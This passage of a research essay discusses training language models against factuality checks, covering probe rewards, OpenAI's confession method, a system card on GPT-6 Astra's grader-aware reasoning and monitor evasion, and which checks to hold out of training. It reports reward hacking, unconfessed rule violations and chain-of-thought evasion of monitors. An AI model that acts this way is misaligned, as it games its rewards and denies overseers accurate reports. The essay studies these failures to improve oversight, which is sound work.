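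Training a model against probes risks changing its activations to satisfy the probes while its text stays wrong. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by having a frozen copy of the original model process the trained model's text and reading the activations from that copy, so the trained model can affect the reward only through its text. It could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen copy represents as true.

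The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but only 10 points came from the model making fewer errors by itself. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the errors those corrections fixed directly. The system therefore still needs to run its probes while the model writes. The probes caught 56 percent of hallucinations, and the model properly corrected or retracted 58 percent of those, which is about a third of all hallucinations.

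Several tests checked for reward hacking. The trained model made about as many checkable claims as before (63.4 and 63.6 per answer), and Gemini preferred its answers to the original's 50.9 percent of the time. The reward probes also picked equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, although this comparison used a single run. These results are evidence against the simplest forms of evasion. But Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so a mistake it made consistently could go undetected. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that training for longer than their 360 steps might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

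### Rewarding an honest report

A model may have less to gain from hiding a fault if admitting it doesn't lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method built on this idea. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. If the generator guessed a case name, it can report the guess in the confession without lowering the reward for its answer.

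In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did not misbehave. If it had misbehaved in 40 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of its violations.

OpenAI also tested the method under reward hacking by deliberately training a model on a weak judge's verdicts on both its answers and its confessions. The answers improved according to the weak judge but got worse according to a stronger evaluator. The confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. This test is unusually direct because it tracks both the apparent and the actual quality of the same answers during training. OpenAI argues that the confessions improved because telling the truth is usually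 easier than inventing a consistent story that passes the judge. That may not hold for a more capable model, and the experiment was small.

Most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. Confessions therefore work better for lies, shortcuts and conscious guesses than for confident false beliefs, such as a firm but mistaken memory of the 2011 ruling. The method also reveals faults without preventing them. If a developer penalized answers for the faults the model confessed, the model would lose its incentive to confess them.

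### Models that reason about their graders

A model can learn to reward hack without any information about the checker, since training reinforces whatever scores well. But a model that reasons about its grader could find weaknesses more deliberately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, updated in September 2026, has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) about how it will be graded or rewarded. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a model may consider the grader's criteria just to understand the task, but it means a good score may reflect knowledge of the test.

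Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade publication Forkast reports a control score of 60.9 percent, up from 16.1. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI ran its monitorability tests both with and without pressure to evade the monitor. Astra's evasions, described earlier, occurred under such pressure.

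These findings do not show that training against checkers caused the decline. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of alignment if Astra also reveals less to a monitor.

A developer can try to preserve the chain of thought as a check by not letting graders read it. Training then does not reward the reasoning directly, although it still reinforces reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers. However, grading the reasoning could make it more accurate. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct answer, which gives more feedback than a single verdict on the answer. But if graders also penalized signs of misconduct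 in the reasoning, the model could learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway.

### Which checks to keep out of training

The case for training on every check is that a check used as a reward can prevent errors, while one held out of training can only block them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding a reward for relevance fixed a problem that the rewards for precision and detail had caused. Using relevance only as a test would have revealed the problem but not fixed it. Combining several checks may also make reward hacking harder, because an answer has to satisfy all of them.

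The argument for keeping some measures out of the reward is that these projects mostly discovered reward hacking through such measures. They found the irrelevant facts through win rates, the short answers through AlpacaEval, and MARCH's shrinking checks by counting questions. OpenAI needed a stronger evaluator to see that its weak judge had failed. Once developers add such a measure to the reward, they need another to find the next problem.

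A held-out check also loses some independence when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. In MARCH's general training run, a version saved every 20 steps gives about 14 to choose from. Picking the best uses less information than four yes-or-no answers, while training used a yes-or-no reward for each of 9,000 questions. Selection therefore fits the model to a check far less than training does, although it still inflates the published score.

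The evidence favours training against some checks and keeping others out of the reward. A check is suitable for training when a model can hardly pass it without doing the right thing, as with a lookup that confirms a quotation. Even then, a model might quote real but irrelevant rulings, so at least one check of relevance and meaning should stay out of the reward. The case for keeping chain-of-thought monitors and confessions out is stronger, because their value depends on the model having little to gain from hiding its faults. Expert review of a random sample should also stay out, since it may be the only check that doesn't share the automatic checkers' mistakes.

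An experiment could compare the two policies by training two copies of a model. One would train on three checks, such as a search for contradictions, a blind rereading of the documents and a citator, and the other on only two of them. Both systems would use all three checks to block answers before delivery. Experts would then label 1,000 random answers from each copy, including blocked ones, after short, medium and long training. At the freelancers' rate in *Confirmation bias*, labelling the 6,000 answers would cost $105,000, less than a third of the estimated cost of Gemini's rewards in the probe experiment.

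Researchers should compare how many wrong answers get through when the copies give the same number of useful answers. If the copy trained on all three checks still does better after long training, holding one out gives up a useful reward. If its lead shrinks or reverses as training continues, the held-out check is more useful as a test than as a reward. Researchers should repeat the comparison with each check held out in turn, since a model may learn to fool a model judge more easily than a citator.

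Researchers could also plant a known weakness, such as by making the contradiction checker ignore the name of the court. A program can count wrong court names without expert help. If these errors become more common during training, the model is exploiting the weakness, and the researchers can see which of the other checks detect it. They could test chain-of-thought monitors similarly, by planting a forbidden shortcut in the training tasks and counting how often the model takes it without the monitor flagging it.
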